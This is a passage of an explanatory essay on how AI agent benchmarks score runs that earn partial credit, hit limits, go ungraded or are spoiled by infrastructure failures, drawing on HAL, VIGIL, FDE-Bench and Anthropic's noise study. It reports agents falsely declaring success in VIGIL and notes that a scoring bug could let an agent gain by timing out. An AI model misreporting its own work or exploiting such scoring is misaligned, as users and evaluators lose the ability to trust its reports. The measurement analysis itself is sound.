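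With the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount to the score, here half a point. On a linear scale from the baseline to the reference, the hundredfold speedup would score 33, and that one task could outweigh dozens of others. On ALE-Bench, for example, 5% of the tasks account for 79% of the total score under linear scoring but 11% under the log-ratio.

The limit of 3 is a convention that keeps weak reference solutions from inflating scores. If the expert had made the program only 0.1% faster, an agent that doubled the speed would score almost 700 without the limit. Dong and colleagues would also leave such tasks out of the benchmark. Some Kaggle measures have no natural zero, so ratios between their values mean little. The proposal for these is a linear score with the same bounds.

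Some tests already measure a number that could be used for partial credit, then discard it. In 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, the test compares a number, such as the running time of a database query, with a threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks and had the tests print the number. On one task, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but Claude's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for each of the other two, a difference that matters to anyone who needs fast code. With only three runs per task, though, the evidence for an overall ranking of the three models was borderline.

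### Averaging scores on different scales

Partial credit makes scores harder to average across tasks, because half marks are easy to get on some tasks and nearly impossible on others. AgentBench was an early benchmark with this problem. Liu and colleagues measure success rates in some of its eight environments and progress, rewards or correct steps in others. Across the 27 models they tested, the average score was 30.7 for web shopping and 3.5 for the lateral thinking puzzles.

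Two older models show what this does to a plain average:

| Model | Web shopping | Puzzles | Plain average | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 61.7 | 7.1 | 34.4 | 2.02 |
| claude-instant (Anthropic) | 49.7 | 12.6 | 31.2 | 2.61 |

Claude-instant worked out far more of the puzzles, but its 5.5-point lead there is smaller than its 12-point deficit in shopping, so it trails text-davinci-003 in a simple average of the two. AgentBench therefore divides each score by the average for that environment. For claude-instant, this gives 49.7 / 30.7 = 1.62 for shopping and 12.6 / 3.5 = 3.60 for the puzzles, and the mean of 2.61 puts it ahead. AgentBench's overall score applies the same calculation to all eight environments, and there text-davinci-003 leads slightly, at 1.71 to 1.60. Liu and colleagues fixed the weights so that later models could use the same scale.

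Easy tasks dominate a plain average only if the scores on them also vary widely. If every model scored 60 on shopping, shopping would add the same amount to every total and change no ranking. Dividing by the average helps because environments with higher averages also tend to have larger gaps between models.

The correction makes one point on the puzzles count almost nine times as much as one point in shopping. The test set has only 50 puzzles, so a few lucky guesses can change the overall score a lot. The weights also depend on which 27 models Liu and colleagues happened to test in 2023.

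### When half the work is worth nothing

If a refund takes two steps, cancelling the order and returning the money, an agent that completes only the first leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money. Subgoal scoring would still give this run 50%, although the customer is worse off than before.

In Yusuf Rossi's run on τ-bench, the agent exchanged the keyboard but not the thermostat. Exchanging the keyboard alone was a mistake because it made the thermostat exchange impossible, even though it sounds worth half marks.

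Subgoals can also favour one way of completing a task. A checklist for repairing a website might give credit for finding the faulty file, editing it and restarting the server. An agent that ran out of time halfway through restoring a good backup would get nothing, though it may have been closer to a working site than an agent that had only found the file. If every completed repair earns full marks, this bias affects only failed runs, so it does less harm than grading whole trajectories against a reference. It can still change a ranking when most runs fail.

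Subgoal credit can substantially raise an agent's score on a task it never completed, such as Task D in the 20 invented runs. Suppose the task has four subgoals. The two runs that ended in wrong answers reached three of them, the two that hit the step limit reached two, and the one with the model-service failure reached none. The agent then scores 50% on Task D instead of zero, and its score over all 20 runs rises from 45% to 57.5%, even if its failures on the other tasks earn nothing. A second agent that completed Task D twice and reached no subgoals in its other three attempts would score only 40% on it. It would rank below the agent that never finished, even though it would be more useful to anyone who needs the task done.

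### Two designs that report both

A benchmark can limit this damage by reporting a pass rate next to the partial score. V-ICAL Bench and Mind2Act World both do this but link the two numbers differently.

*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn from demonstration videos. The agents watch the videos and then attempt 342 tasks, mostly in simple video games. They keep credit for their progress however the run ends, whether they reach the step limit, repeatedly write invalid actions, exceed the model's context limit or die in the game. For many tasks, the score is the agent's reward as a percentage of a target that experts set, kept between 0 and 100. An agent that collects 45 points towards a target of 90 scores 50 even if it then dies, though some games cap the score after a death.

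A separate rule decides whether the run passes. In Flappy Bird, an agent passes once it gets through one gap between the pipes, but must get through three to complete the task. A run can therefore pass with a modest score. The best model, Seed-2.1-Pro, has a pass rate of 58% and an average score of 54.4.

The two measures can even give opposite results on whether the videos help. With the videos, Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 30.7 to 32.5, but its pass rate fell from 37% to 31%. Fan and colleagues also report that an agent picking actions at random scores 14.0.

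*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind2Act World, which has 30 simulated robot tasks, each with its own method for awarding up to 100 points. The benchmark measures both points and success, and a run gets 100 points only if it succeeds. In one food-service task, the robot earns credit for each requested item that it leaves in the right tray, but to succeed it must also complete every order and retrieve the trays. Any sequence of actions that obeys the rules can succeed.

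Partial credit adds little to the best agent's results. On the memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 52.7% of runs and has an average score of 53.9, so its failed runs earned an average of only about 2.5 points. But agents with similar scores can complete different shares of their runs. On the physical execution tasks, the robot-control models π0.5 and G0.5 score 15.9 and 16.0 but complete 12.0% and 13.4% of their runs.

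The task score is most useful on tasks that no system completes. On eight of the 30 tasks, none of the nine systems tested ever succeeded, so only partial credit could show whether one system got further than another. Huang and colleagues caution that the scales differ and that scores on different tasks are not comparable, but they still average the scores within groups of ten tasks. These averages partly reflect how generous each task's scoring rule is, so it is safer to compare systems task by task.

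### Matching the score to the task

Whether a benchmark should give partial credit depends partly on whether the user would rather have unfinished work than none. For refunds, bookings and bank transfers, the user often would not, so the headline score should be pass/fail. The same goes for most bug repairs, because a project can rarely use a patch that fixes half a bug. Developers can still count completed subgoals to find out where an agent got stuck.

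The share of subgoals completed is a sound score when each subgoal is useful by itself. An agent that correctly files 15 of 20 invoices has saved someone time, provided that it left the other five alone instead of misfiling them. The benchmark should subtract points for damage, and it should score results instead of steps so that agents can get the same credit for reaching the same result in different ways.

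Giving credit for progress however a run ends makes sense in a game, where the goal is to score points. It also makes sense for tasks that are still too hard for every agent, as long as the pass rate and a random agent's score are reported next to the partial score.

Continuous scores suit work such as making code faster or predictions more accurate, where any improvement is worth something. The benchmark must first check that the result is valid, or an agent could score well with a fast program that gives wrong answers. A threshold is better when the task has a fixed requirement, such as a response time that a control system must meet. Matching the median entrant in an old Kaggle competition or earning a gold medal is not a requirement of this kind, so a benchmark that uses such thresholds can publish the pass rate at several of them without extra runs.

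## Runs that hit a limit or stop early

In an ordinary run, the agent finishes the work, declares that it is done, and the harness calls the grader. These events usually happen so close together that benchmarks treat them as one, but each can happen without the others. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to turn on a lamp. The agent may turn it on, fail to notice, and wander around the house until it runs out of steps. Another agent may declare success while the lamp is still off. If the harness never calls the grader, a stored score of 0 doesn't show whether the lamp is on.

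A benchmark that publishes a single success rate scores all these runs as zero. But they need different fixes, and in the last case there may be nothing wrong with the agent.

### Three rules for a run that hits a limit

When the harness stops a run at a limit, the agent has usually not declared anything. Benchmarks handle such runs in one of three ways:

- Automatic zero. The harness records a failure without looking at the work.
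- Grading what is left. The harness calls the grader on whatever state the agent left behind, as Terminal-Bench and FDE-Bench do.
- Required report. The run passes only if the work is done and the agent correctly said so before the limit.

Four of the 20 invented runs hit a limit, and one of them, on Task C, had already completed the task. If runs that hit a limit automatically score zero, the agent passes 9 of 20 runs, or 45%. If the benchmark instead grades whatever state those runs left behind, the Task C run also passes, which makes 10 of 20, or 50%. If the agent must also submit a report to pass, the score returns to 45%, assuming that it reported correctly in all nine runs that finished normally and passed.

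Automatic zeros are simple, and they suit tasks where late work is useless. But they also fail an agent that had done the work and was double-checking it when time ran out. Grading the state at the end of the run avoids this, but it can reward luck. If a τ-bench request is forbidden by the policy, an agent that repeats itself without changing the database leaves it in exactly the state that counts as correct.

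*RestoreBench* avoids the choice by ending a run at the first successful repair, which is practical because checking a repair in the simulator takes little compute. This approach would work poorly for tasks with hidden tests, since an agent could keep submitting guesses until the run ended. It also doesn't measure whether the agent would have stopped at the right time on its own.

### How far the rule can move a ranking

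FDE-Bench allows 35 to 55 tool calls per task, and 40 on most tasks. When the agent submits its work or hits a limit, the harness collects the configuration files, tears down the live environment and rebuilds the system from the files alone. A complete set of files therefore passes even if the agent never submitted it, which is why 123 of the 226 runs that hit a step or time limit counted as solved.

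*FDE-Bench* publishes these counts for each model, so readers can calculate how automatic zeros would have affected the scores. Each model attempted 136 tasks, once each.

| Model | Runs that hit a limit | Solved among these | Published score | Score with automatic zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 42 | 27 | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 24 | 15 | 72.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | 2 | 69.9% | 68.4% |
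| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 31 | 69.9% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44 | 26 | 66.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 61 | 22 | 52.9% | 36.8% |

Gemini-3.6-Flash drops from first place to fourth, and GPT-5.6-Luna climbs from sixth to second. The rankings change because the models work differently. GPT-5.6-Terra typically used 9 tool calls, while Gemini-3.6-Flash used 35. Slow servers can't explain the change, because all but one of the 226 runs hit the step limit.

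The last column probably overstates the effect of actually changing the rule. The agents knew their budget, but the scoring didn't penalize them for failing to submit. If they had been told that unsubmitted work wouldn't count, some would presumably have submitted earlier.

*Benchmarks as Software* reports that only 11.8% of graded timeouts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 passed. On FDE-Bench, 54% of limit stops passed. One likely reason for the difference is that an FDE-Bench agent can have working files early and spend its remaining steps testing them, while an agent that is still compiling a program at the deadline has little finished work to grade. Timeouts also account for more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench, with shares ranging from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The length of the time limit therefore probably matters more on Terminal-Bench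 than the rule for grading runs that time out.

### Scoring the work and the report separately

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, VIGIL, applies two of the three rules to the same runs. It has 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, ranging from clicking on a visible object to moving an obstacle before using something behind it. At each step the agent sees one image from its own viewpoint. It gets no message about whether an action worked, so it can't just repeat a confirmation. To finish, it has to report a status such as "success", "open" or "off" within a limit of 5 to 40 steps, depending on the kind of task.

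A program then computes two scores:

- W is 1 if the final state of the house meets the goal.
- B is 1 if W is 1, the agent's last action was a report, and the report matches the true state.

If the agent runs out of steps before it reports, B is 0 regardless of what the agent achieved. W is therefore the score the run would get if graded on what it left behind, and B is the score when a report is required.

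| Model | W | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 30.7% | 26.4% | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 4.1 |

Doubao and InternVL reach the goal almost equally often, but their scores differ by 19.7 points when a correct report is also required. This requirement reverses the order of the two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B. The version that reasons at length before acting reaches the goal on fewer tasks than the other version, but it passes more tasks when the report must also be correct.

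InternVL met the goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps without reporting, mostly because it kept moving around the house. When models did report correctly, they did so on average within one or two steps of reaching the goal, so the runs without a report don't look like slow, careful checking that a few more steps would have completed.

Getting stuck doesn't fully explain the missing reports either. Chen and colleagues reran the tasks with two extra signals, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. Neither signal indicated whether the task was complete. Doubao's W rose by 12.1 points and its B by 12.6. InternVL hit far fewer blocked paths, but its B rose by only 1.5 points.

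A model with poor judgment can still have a small gap between W and B. Claude Sonnet 4 has one of the smaller gaps in the table, but 69.9% of its runs ended in a false report. It rarely reached the goal, so it had few completed tasks to leave unreported. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal.

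The gap also mixes two kinds of error. One of the eight kinds of task only requires the agent to look at an object and report its state, such as whether a lamp is on. A low B on these tasks mostly reflects wrong or missing answers, since there is no work to complete. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring a report may itself expose failures that would stay hidden if agents only had to stop.

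Whether a missing report should fail the run depends on who uses the result. Someone waiting for a household robot needs to know when it has finished, and a robot that reports a closed door as open could cause trouble. The report matters much less if a company collects an agent's files at a fixed hour and tests them anyway. A benchmark can serve both users with almost no extra work by recording one score that requires the report and one that doesn't.

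### The runs that HAL never graded

The agent's declaration can also determine whether the grader runs at all, as happened on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which lists the defective τ-bench tasks. HAL runs many models and benchmarks through one shared harness, which its founding paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, presents as a way to eliminate common implementation bugs.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was made for this benchmark, and the Generalist is meant to work on many benchmarks. The Generalist did badly. On HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, DeepSeek V3 scores 44% in Tool-Calling and 18% in the Generalist. A reader of the page would conclude that using a general-purpose scaffold greatly lowers accuracy.

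In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced the difference to the way runs end. τ-bench compares the databases only when a run formally ends, either because the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as the transfer to a human, or because the simulated customer replies with the stop marker. The Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The customer didn't ask for this message and usually doesn't reply with the stop marker. When it doesn't, no further step follows, so τ-bench never compares the databases and HAL stores the run with a score of 0.

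τ-bench did grade runs in which the Generalist gave up and transferred the customer to a human, because the transfer triggers the grader. Perversely, it usually didn't grade runs in which the agent rebooked the flight and said goodbye.

Liu found the ungraded runs through a second flaw. To grade a run, τ-bench replays the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used, and the environment adds those actions to the list of what the agent did. HAL saved the whole list. A copy of the reference solution in the record therefore shows that the grader ran. By this test and the recorded scores, the grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded runs stopped after a median of nine actions, nowhere near a step limit. (Liu's first count, in September 2026, looked for the copy only at the end of each record and missed 73 graded Generalist runs.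 The 51% comes from the corrected count.)

Liu then graded the missing runs by replaying the agents' recorded actions and applying τ-bench's own rule, without rerunning any model. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed, so its 13-point lead disappeared and the two agents tied. With DeepSeek V3, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.37, compared with 0.38 for Tool-Calling.

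The two scaffolds tie in the pooled results, but the Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before. For five of those seven, the gap is now three points or less, and 40 to 82 Generalist runs per model are too few to settle differences that small. The scaffolds also have different step budgets, and Tool-Calling gives the model the airline's policy directly, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it.

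Most of the gain comes from tasks where the correct solution only looks things up. τ-bench passes any run on these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, which is also why a silent agent can score 38%, so a pass on one of them doesn't show that HAL overlooked completed work. Giving the Generalist credit for these runs is still fair, because Tool-Calling was already getting it. The best evidence of overlooked work comes from tasks that require a change to the database. Accuracy on those rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and in all 23 of the newly passing runs, the agent had made the required change itself.

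The replay method seems reliable. Liu reran the grader on the 1,951 records it had already scored and reproduced every score. Replaying only the agent's own actions gave the recorded score in 84% of the graded Generalist runs. Nearly all the disagreements were recorded passes that the replay scored as failures, so 0.43 may be slightly too low. It is also an uncertain measure of ability, because *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks.

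Liu reported the problem to HAL's maintainers on September 3, 2026. On October 7, one replied that the team had reproduced it on its own archive and added notes to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. As of early November, the old scores and the archived records were unchanged. Anyone who downloaded the records earlier or copied the scores into a paper won't see the notes.

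### Reporting the graded fraction

Liu proposes that every leaderboard state the share of runs that reached the grader and count the rest separately. An entry such as "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have made most readers suspicious. The harness needs only a few lines of code to produce it.

In the invented data, a benchmark that automatically gives zeros to runs that hit a limit or stop early would report 45%, with 14 of 20 runs graded. A benchmark that grades what those runs left behind would report 50%, with 18 of 20 graded, because only the two infrastructure failures go ungraded. Readers can use the fraction of runs graded to see which rule produced the score and how many zeros come from runs that no grader examined.

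A low fraction is a warning sign, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Runs can fail to reach the grader because the sandbox crashed, because the harness is designed to give some runs an automatic zero, or because of a bug like HAL's. A high fraction doesn't show that the grader scored the runs correctly. The number is most useful when the benchmark reports it for each agent, since an error that affects every agent equally distorts a ranking less. HAL's bug distorted the ranking so much because it affected only one of the two scaffolds.

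An even better harness would call the grader whenever the agent's program exits, for whatever reason, and record separately whether the agent declared that it was done.

### The budget is part of the question

A success rate always measures how many tasks an agent can complete within a particular budget, such as 40 minutes. Leaderboards seldom present it that way, and the budget often has little to do with what users need. Terminal-Bench's original contributors set time limits based on their own use of resources. For version 2.1, the maintainers raised time, memory and processor limits that had been too tight to about 50% above what the reference solution and tests needed, and otherwise tried to keep the difficulty the contributors had intended. RestoreBench set its limits to keep running times and model costs manageable.

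*Benchmarks as Software* tested the effect of time limits by giving some of the agents on Terminal-Bench up to 32 times the normal time. One comparison ran OpenAI's models in both Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and Terminus-2, the plain scaffold that Terminal-Bench uses as a baseline. At the normal limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared with the longer limit. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

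The longer runs suggest that Terminus-2 lowers GPT 5.4's score at the normal limit mostly by making the model slower, not less capable. The 20-point difference is as large as many differences between models, and it depended mainly on the time limit. The comparison covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show that more time would close the gaps between other scaffolds.

### Whether slowness should count as failure

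There is a good case for counting a slow run as a failed one, because people who use agents are often waiting for the result and pay for the computing time. An agent that takes a day to fix a bug is worse at the job than one that takes ten minutes. A fixed limit also applies equally to every agent. Without one, an agent could keep trying different approaches until something passed, and its score would reflect persistence more than skill.

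The opposing argument is that a fixed limit hides what an agent can do, because an agent two minutes from a correct solution gets the same score as one that made no progress. This is a serious flaw if the aim is to find out whether a model has some ability at all, such as breaking into a computer network. An attacker can let the model run all night, so a low score on a 20-minute test would be falsely reassuring.

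Elapsed time is also a flawed measure of an agent's speed. It includes the time the model provider takes to respond, so the same agent can pass when the provider is quiet and time out when it is busy. A clock that leaves out waiting, like the second one in UK AISI's harness, reduces this problem. Counting steps or tokens reduces it further, but a step can be anything from listing a folder to training a model for an hour.

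I would not try to settle this with one universal rule, because the two sides are asking different questions.

A company choosing an agent for live customer service needs a time limit based on how long its customers will wait, and it should count late runs as failures. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs a limit high enough that hardly any run reaches it. Both kinds of reader use public leaderboards, so scores based on a single limit will mislead one of them.

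### Plotting the score against the budget

A leaderboard can plot the success rate against the budget, so that readers can look up the results for whichever limit applies to them. Suppose a fast agent completes 50% of its tasks within 10 minutes and 55% within an hour, while a slow agent completes 20% within 10 minutes and 70% within an hour. The fast agent leads by 30 points with a 10-minute limit but trails by 15 with a one-hour limit, so their curves cross somewhere in between.

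One set of long runs can be enough to draw such a curve. If the harness records when each run finished, evaluators can count the runs that had finished and passed by any shorter limit. But an agent told it has an hour may plan differently from one told it has 10 minutes, so the first 10 minutes of a long run are not quite the same as a 10-minute run. A benchmark that grades the state of the environment when a run stops would also need a saved copy of the environment at each shorter limit.

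*Benchmarks as Software* draws these curves for six combinations of model and scaffold. Each curve plots the estimated share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of several attempts against the time or number of output tokens allowed. An early rise indicates an efficient agent. The height at which a curve levels off shows how much the agent can do when the budget is no longer the main obstacle.

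GLM 5.1, from Z.ai, solves a large share of the tasks on a small budget. GPT 5.4 also solves many but needs more tokens. The smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen 3.5, improve as the budget grows, then level off at a lower share of tasks solved. Gemma has few timeouts left by that point, so more time would probably not help. The Qwen models still had some timeouts even with 32 times the normal limit, so their curves might have risen a little further.

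The curves reflect the combined effect of the model and its scaffold. GLM 5.1 ran in Claude Code, while the other five models ran in Terminus-2, and the comparison with Codex suggests that Terminus-2 can slow a model down considerably. Some of GLM's early lead may therefore be due to Claude Code.

Only some of the agents got the extra time because long limits are expensive. The cost rises less than 32-fold, though, because an agent that finishes early doesn't use the rest of its allowance. Most of the extra money goes on runs that would otherwise have timed out, and a short limit provides the least information about those runs.

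## Crashes and outages: which runs to count

A time limit is part of the task, so a run that reaches it still gives some information about the agent. When a server goes down during a run, the result may have nothing to do with the agent. A server went down in two of the 20 invented runs, one on Task C and one on Task D. If runs that hit a limit score zero, the agent has nine passes, and its score can range from 45% to 64%, depending on which of the other runs count.

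### Where the agent's responsibility ends

Evaluators can identify infrastructure failures by checking whether the equipment provided the resources the benchmark specifies. If a task comes with 6 GB of memory and the agent's program needs 10, the failure is the agent's. If the program ran out of memory because another run had taken half of those 6 GB, it was an infrastructure failure. Many real cases are harder to classify.

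A model service may refuse a request because it is overloaded. That is an equipment problem, since the same request would have gone through an hour later. But a provider's safety system can also refuse a request because of its content. In *Accelerate Bench*, safety classifiers stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs because they flagged work on scientific programs as cybersecurity or biology. The benchmark's score is the average share of running time that an agent saves. Opus scores 59.4% if the stopped runs count as zeros and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks alone.

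Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold normally passes a flagged request to an older Claude model. The evaluators' gateway sent every request to Opus 5.5, so this fallback could not work. An ordinary user would probably have got a finished program, which is a reason to attribute the failure to the gateway. But a score labelled "Opus 5.5" arguably shouldn't include another model's work. *Accelerate Bench* notes that other evaluators handle this differently. Artificial Analysis scores attempts completed by a fallback model the same way as any others, while Vals AI publishes one score that includes the fallback's results and one that counts those tasks as failures. Publishing both scores seems best, because some readers may want to know about the model and others about the product.

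The choice affects the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leads with 67.4% on all 32 tasks. Opus's 65.6% covers only 29 of them, so comparing the two scores directly would be unfair. The published figures imply that Sonnet scores about 68% on the same 29 tasks, so most of its eight-point lead on all 32 comes from the three stopped runs.

Tool errors are often a normal part of the task. In *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents answer clinical questions by querying a database of hospital records. A badly written query returns an error, which the agent should read before trying again. If the database itself stops responding, the run is spoiled and could even end in a false pass. Half of the questions have no supported answer, for instance because the patient received no insulin after the test result in question, and the correct reply is then "NULL". An agent might also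 reply NULL because all its queries had failed, so the benchmark gives credit only if the agent retrieved evidence that the answer does not exist. GPT-4.1 replied NULL to 80.6% of the questions with no supported answer, but only 35.3% of those replies met this requirement.

The simulated user is part of the test setup, and it can fail without producing an error message. If the language model that plays a τ-bench customer gives the wrong order number, or says goodbye before making its second request, the run still ends normally, and someone has to read the trajectory to notice the mistake. Evaluators who read only the failed runs will miss mistakes that helped the agent pass, such as the customer revealing too much.

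Grader crashes are the easiest to repair because the agent's work may still exist. If the harness saved the final state, evaluators can fix the grader and run it again without rerunning the agent. Masters and colleagues found that VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, raises an error when it cannot parse its judge model's verdict and then omits the task from the results.

Some grading faults look just like the agent's failures. *Accelerate Bench* graded 173 finished programs twice more with the same grader. Three programs failed to run in one grading but not in the other. An evaluator who graded only once could have recorded all three as broken.

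### Anthropic's experiment with memory limits

Running out of memory is the hardest case, because it depends on both how much the agent uses and how much the evaluator allows. *Accelerate Bench* blames the agent, which is reasonable if the limit leaves enough room for good solutions. Some memory limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were too low even for the reference solution, and *Benchmarks as Software* notes that sandbox providers also differ in how they enforce limits.

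Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, measures how much infrastructure problems affect benchmark scores. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, its scores did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks failed because of errors in the containers, the sealed-off environments in which the agents work.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's cluster reserved that amount for each container and killed any container that exceeded it, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed the limit for a while.

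Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The Claude model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points above baseline (p < 0.01) |

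Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. Raising it further also made the tasks easier, because agents could install large packages or run test suites that need a lot of memory. Between the threefold limit and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points but the success rate rose by almost 4, so preventing crashes cannot explain the whole increase.

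One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and finish within the limit. A tight limit therefore favours agents that work with few resources, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of heavy tools. Anthropic considers both worth testing, but readers cannot tell which one the benchmark tested unless the score is reported with the resource setting.

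The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, giving agents five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources to reserve for a container and the limit at which to kill it. The gap between the two should be wide enough to absorb spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two settings don't differ noticeably. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount meets this condition. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than three points until evaluators document and match their settings.

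Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model and replies that exceed its maximum length. The maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals, so those tasks don't count toward any agent's score. The overlong replies are another borderline case, because an agent is at fault for rambling but the evaluators had also chosen a lower limit than the model allows. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit its output limit when the maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens.

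### Four ways to treat a spoiled run

Once evaluators decide that an equipment failure spoiled a run, they can score it zero, drop it, replace it with a new run, or withhold the agent's result until they fix the problem.

The benchmark for the coding assistant Aider scores such runs zero. According to Masters and colleagues, a run that ends in a software exception stays in the denominator but doesn't count as a pass. This rule is simple, and nobody can improve a score by blaming failures on the equipment. But it also penalizes an agent for problems at its provider, and two agents that ran on different days may not have faced the same conditions.

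AgentBench and WebArena exclude runs that hit an error. AgentBench's denominator includes only runs without a recorded error. WebArena's code logs the error, moves on to the next task and averages the scores of the tasks that ran without one. This avoids giving an agent a zero it doesn't deserve, but different agents' scores can then be based on different sets of tasks.

*γ-Scape* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests four systems that control a simulated household robot on 220 tasks, and repeats invalid runs until each system has three valid attempts at every task. A run is invalid only if an infrastructure failure prevents evaluation. When a robot lost an object during a turn and later lost the support of its wheels, the run counted as a failure. The simulation pauses while waiting for the model's response, so a slow model service does not change what happens to the robot.

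Replacing runs lost to outages matters a lot here because Zhang and colleagues report the best of the three attempts. A system that succeeds on a task 10% of the time has a 27% chance of at least one success in three attempts but only 19% in two, so counting an outage as a failed attempt would lower its expected score on that task.

Withholding a result is the strictest policy. *Accelerate Bench* leaves Gemini-3.8-Flash out of the results for version 1.1 because its runs were not yet complete. Qiao and colleagues similarly corrected faulty questions that reviewers found and re-evaluated the affected tasks before reporting any results. Withholding avoids publishing a score that later turns out to be wrong, but it can take a long time. It can also help an agent that keeps crashing, since having no score looks better than having a low one.

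Some software lets the evaluator make this choice with a setting. The April 2026 version of Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation harness, shows errors in individual runs by default. Masters and colleagues found that if the evaluator turns this off, as many do, the score no longer includes a count of each kind of failure. When a run hits an error, the original τ-bench writes a short placeholder record and does not retry the run.

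The policies give these scores on the 20 invented runs, with zeros for runs that hit a limit unless the table says otherwise:

| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score both infrastructure failures zero | 9/20 | 45% |
| Drop them and pool the remaining runs | 9/18 | 50% |
| Drop them and average the four tasks | (100 + 60 + 25 + 0)/4 | 46.25% |
| Count only runs that finished normally | 9/14 | 64% |
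| Replace them | 9, 10 or 11 out of 20 | 45%, 50% or 55% |
| Withhold the result | None | None yet |

Pooling gives a higher score than averaging the tasks because both infrastructure failures happened on hard tasks. Dropping those runs leaves five runs each for Tasks A and B but only four each for C and D. The easy tasks then make up more of the total, which raises the pooled score even though the agent performed no better. Averaging within each task first gives all four tasks equal weight.

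The 64% comes from also dropping the four runs that hit a limit. Few people would defend this as a deliberate policy, but it is easy to do by accident if the code records every abnormal ending as an error. AgentBoard, another benchmark in the audit by Masters and colleagues, writes timed-out runs of its web tasks to an error file and never adds them to the list of scores. An agent could therefore improve its score by timing out on tasks it would otherwise fail.

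Evaluators can also report a range. The agent's score would be 45% if both spoiled runs would have failed and 55% if both would have passed. This range requires no assumption about the spoiled runs, and its width equals their share of all runs, which is 10% here. If a quarter of the runs were spoiled, the range would be 25 points wide, too wide to rank most agents. In that case, evaluators need to rerun the tasks or make a good case that the spoiled runs resemble the others.

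### When dropping runs is fair

Dropping spoiled runs leaves the expected score unchanged only if faults are unrelated to success. In other words, faults must be equally likely to hit a run that would have passed and a run that would have failed. Let p be the share of runs that would pass on perfect equipment, f₁ the share of would-be passes that faults destroy, and f₀ the share of would-be failures that they destroy. After dropping the spoiled runs, the expected score is approximately

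p(1 − f₁) / [p(1 − f₁) + (1 − p)(1 − f₀)]

This equals p if f₁ and f₀ are the same. Suppose instead that an agent attempts 200 runs, of which 100 would pass, and faults destroy 5 of the would-be passes and 20 of the would-be failures. Excluding the spoiled runs leaves 95 passes in 175 runs, or 54%, although the true rate is 50%. Scoring them zero gives 95 passes in 200 runs, or 47.5%, which is closer to the true rate in this example, even though it counts faults against the agent that it did not cause.

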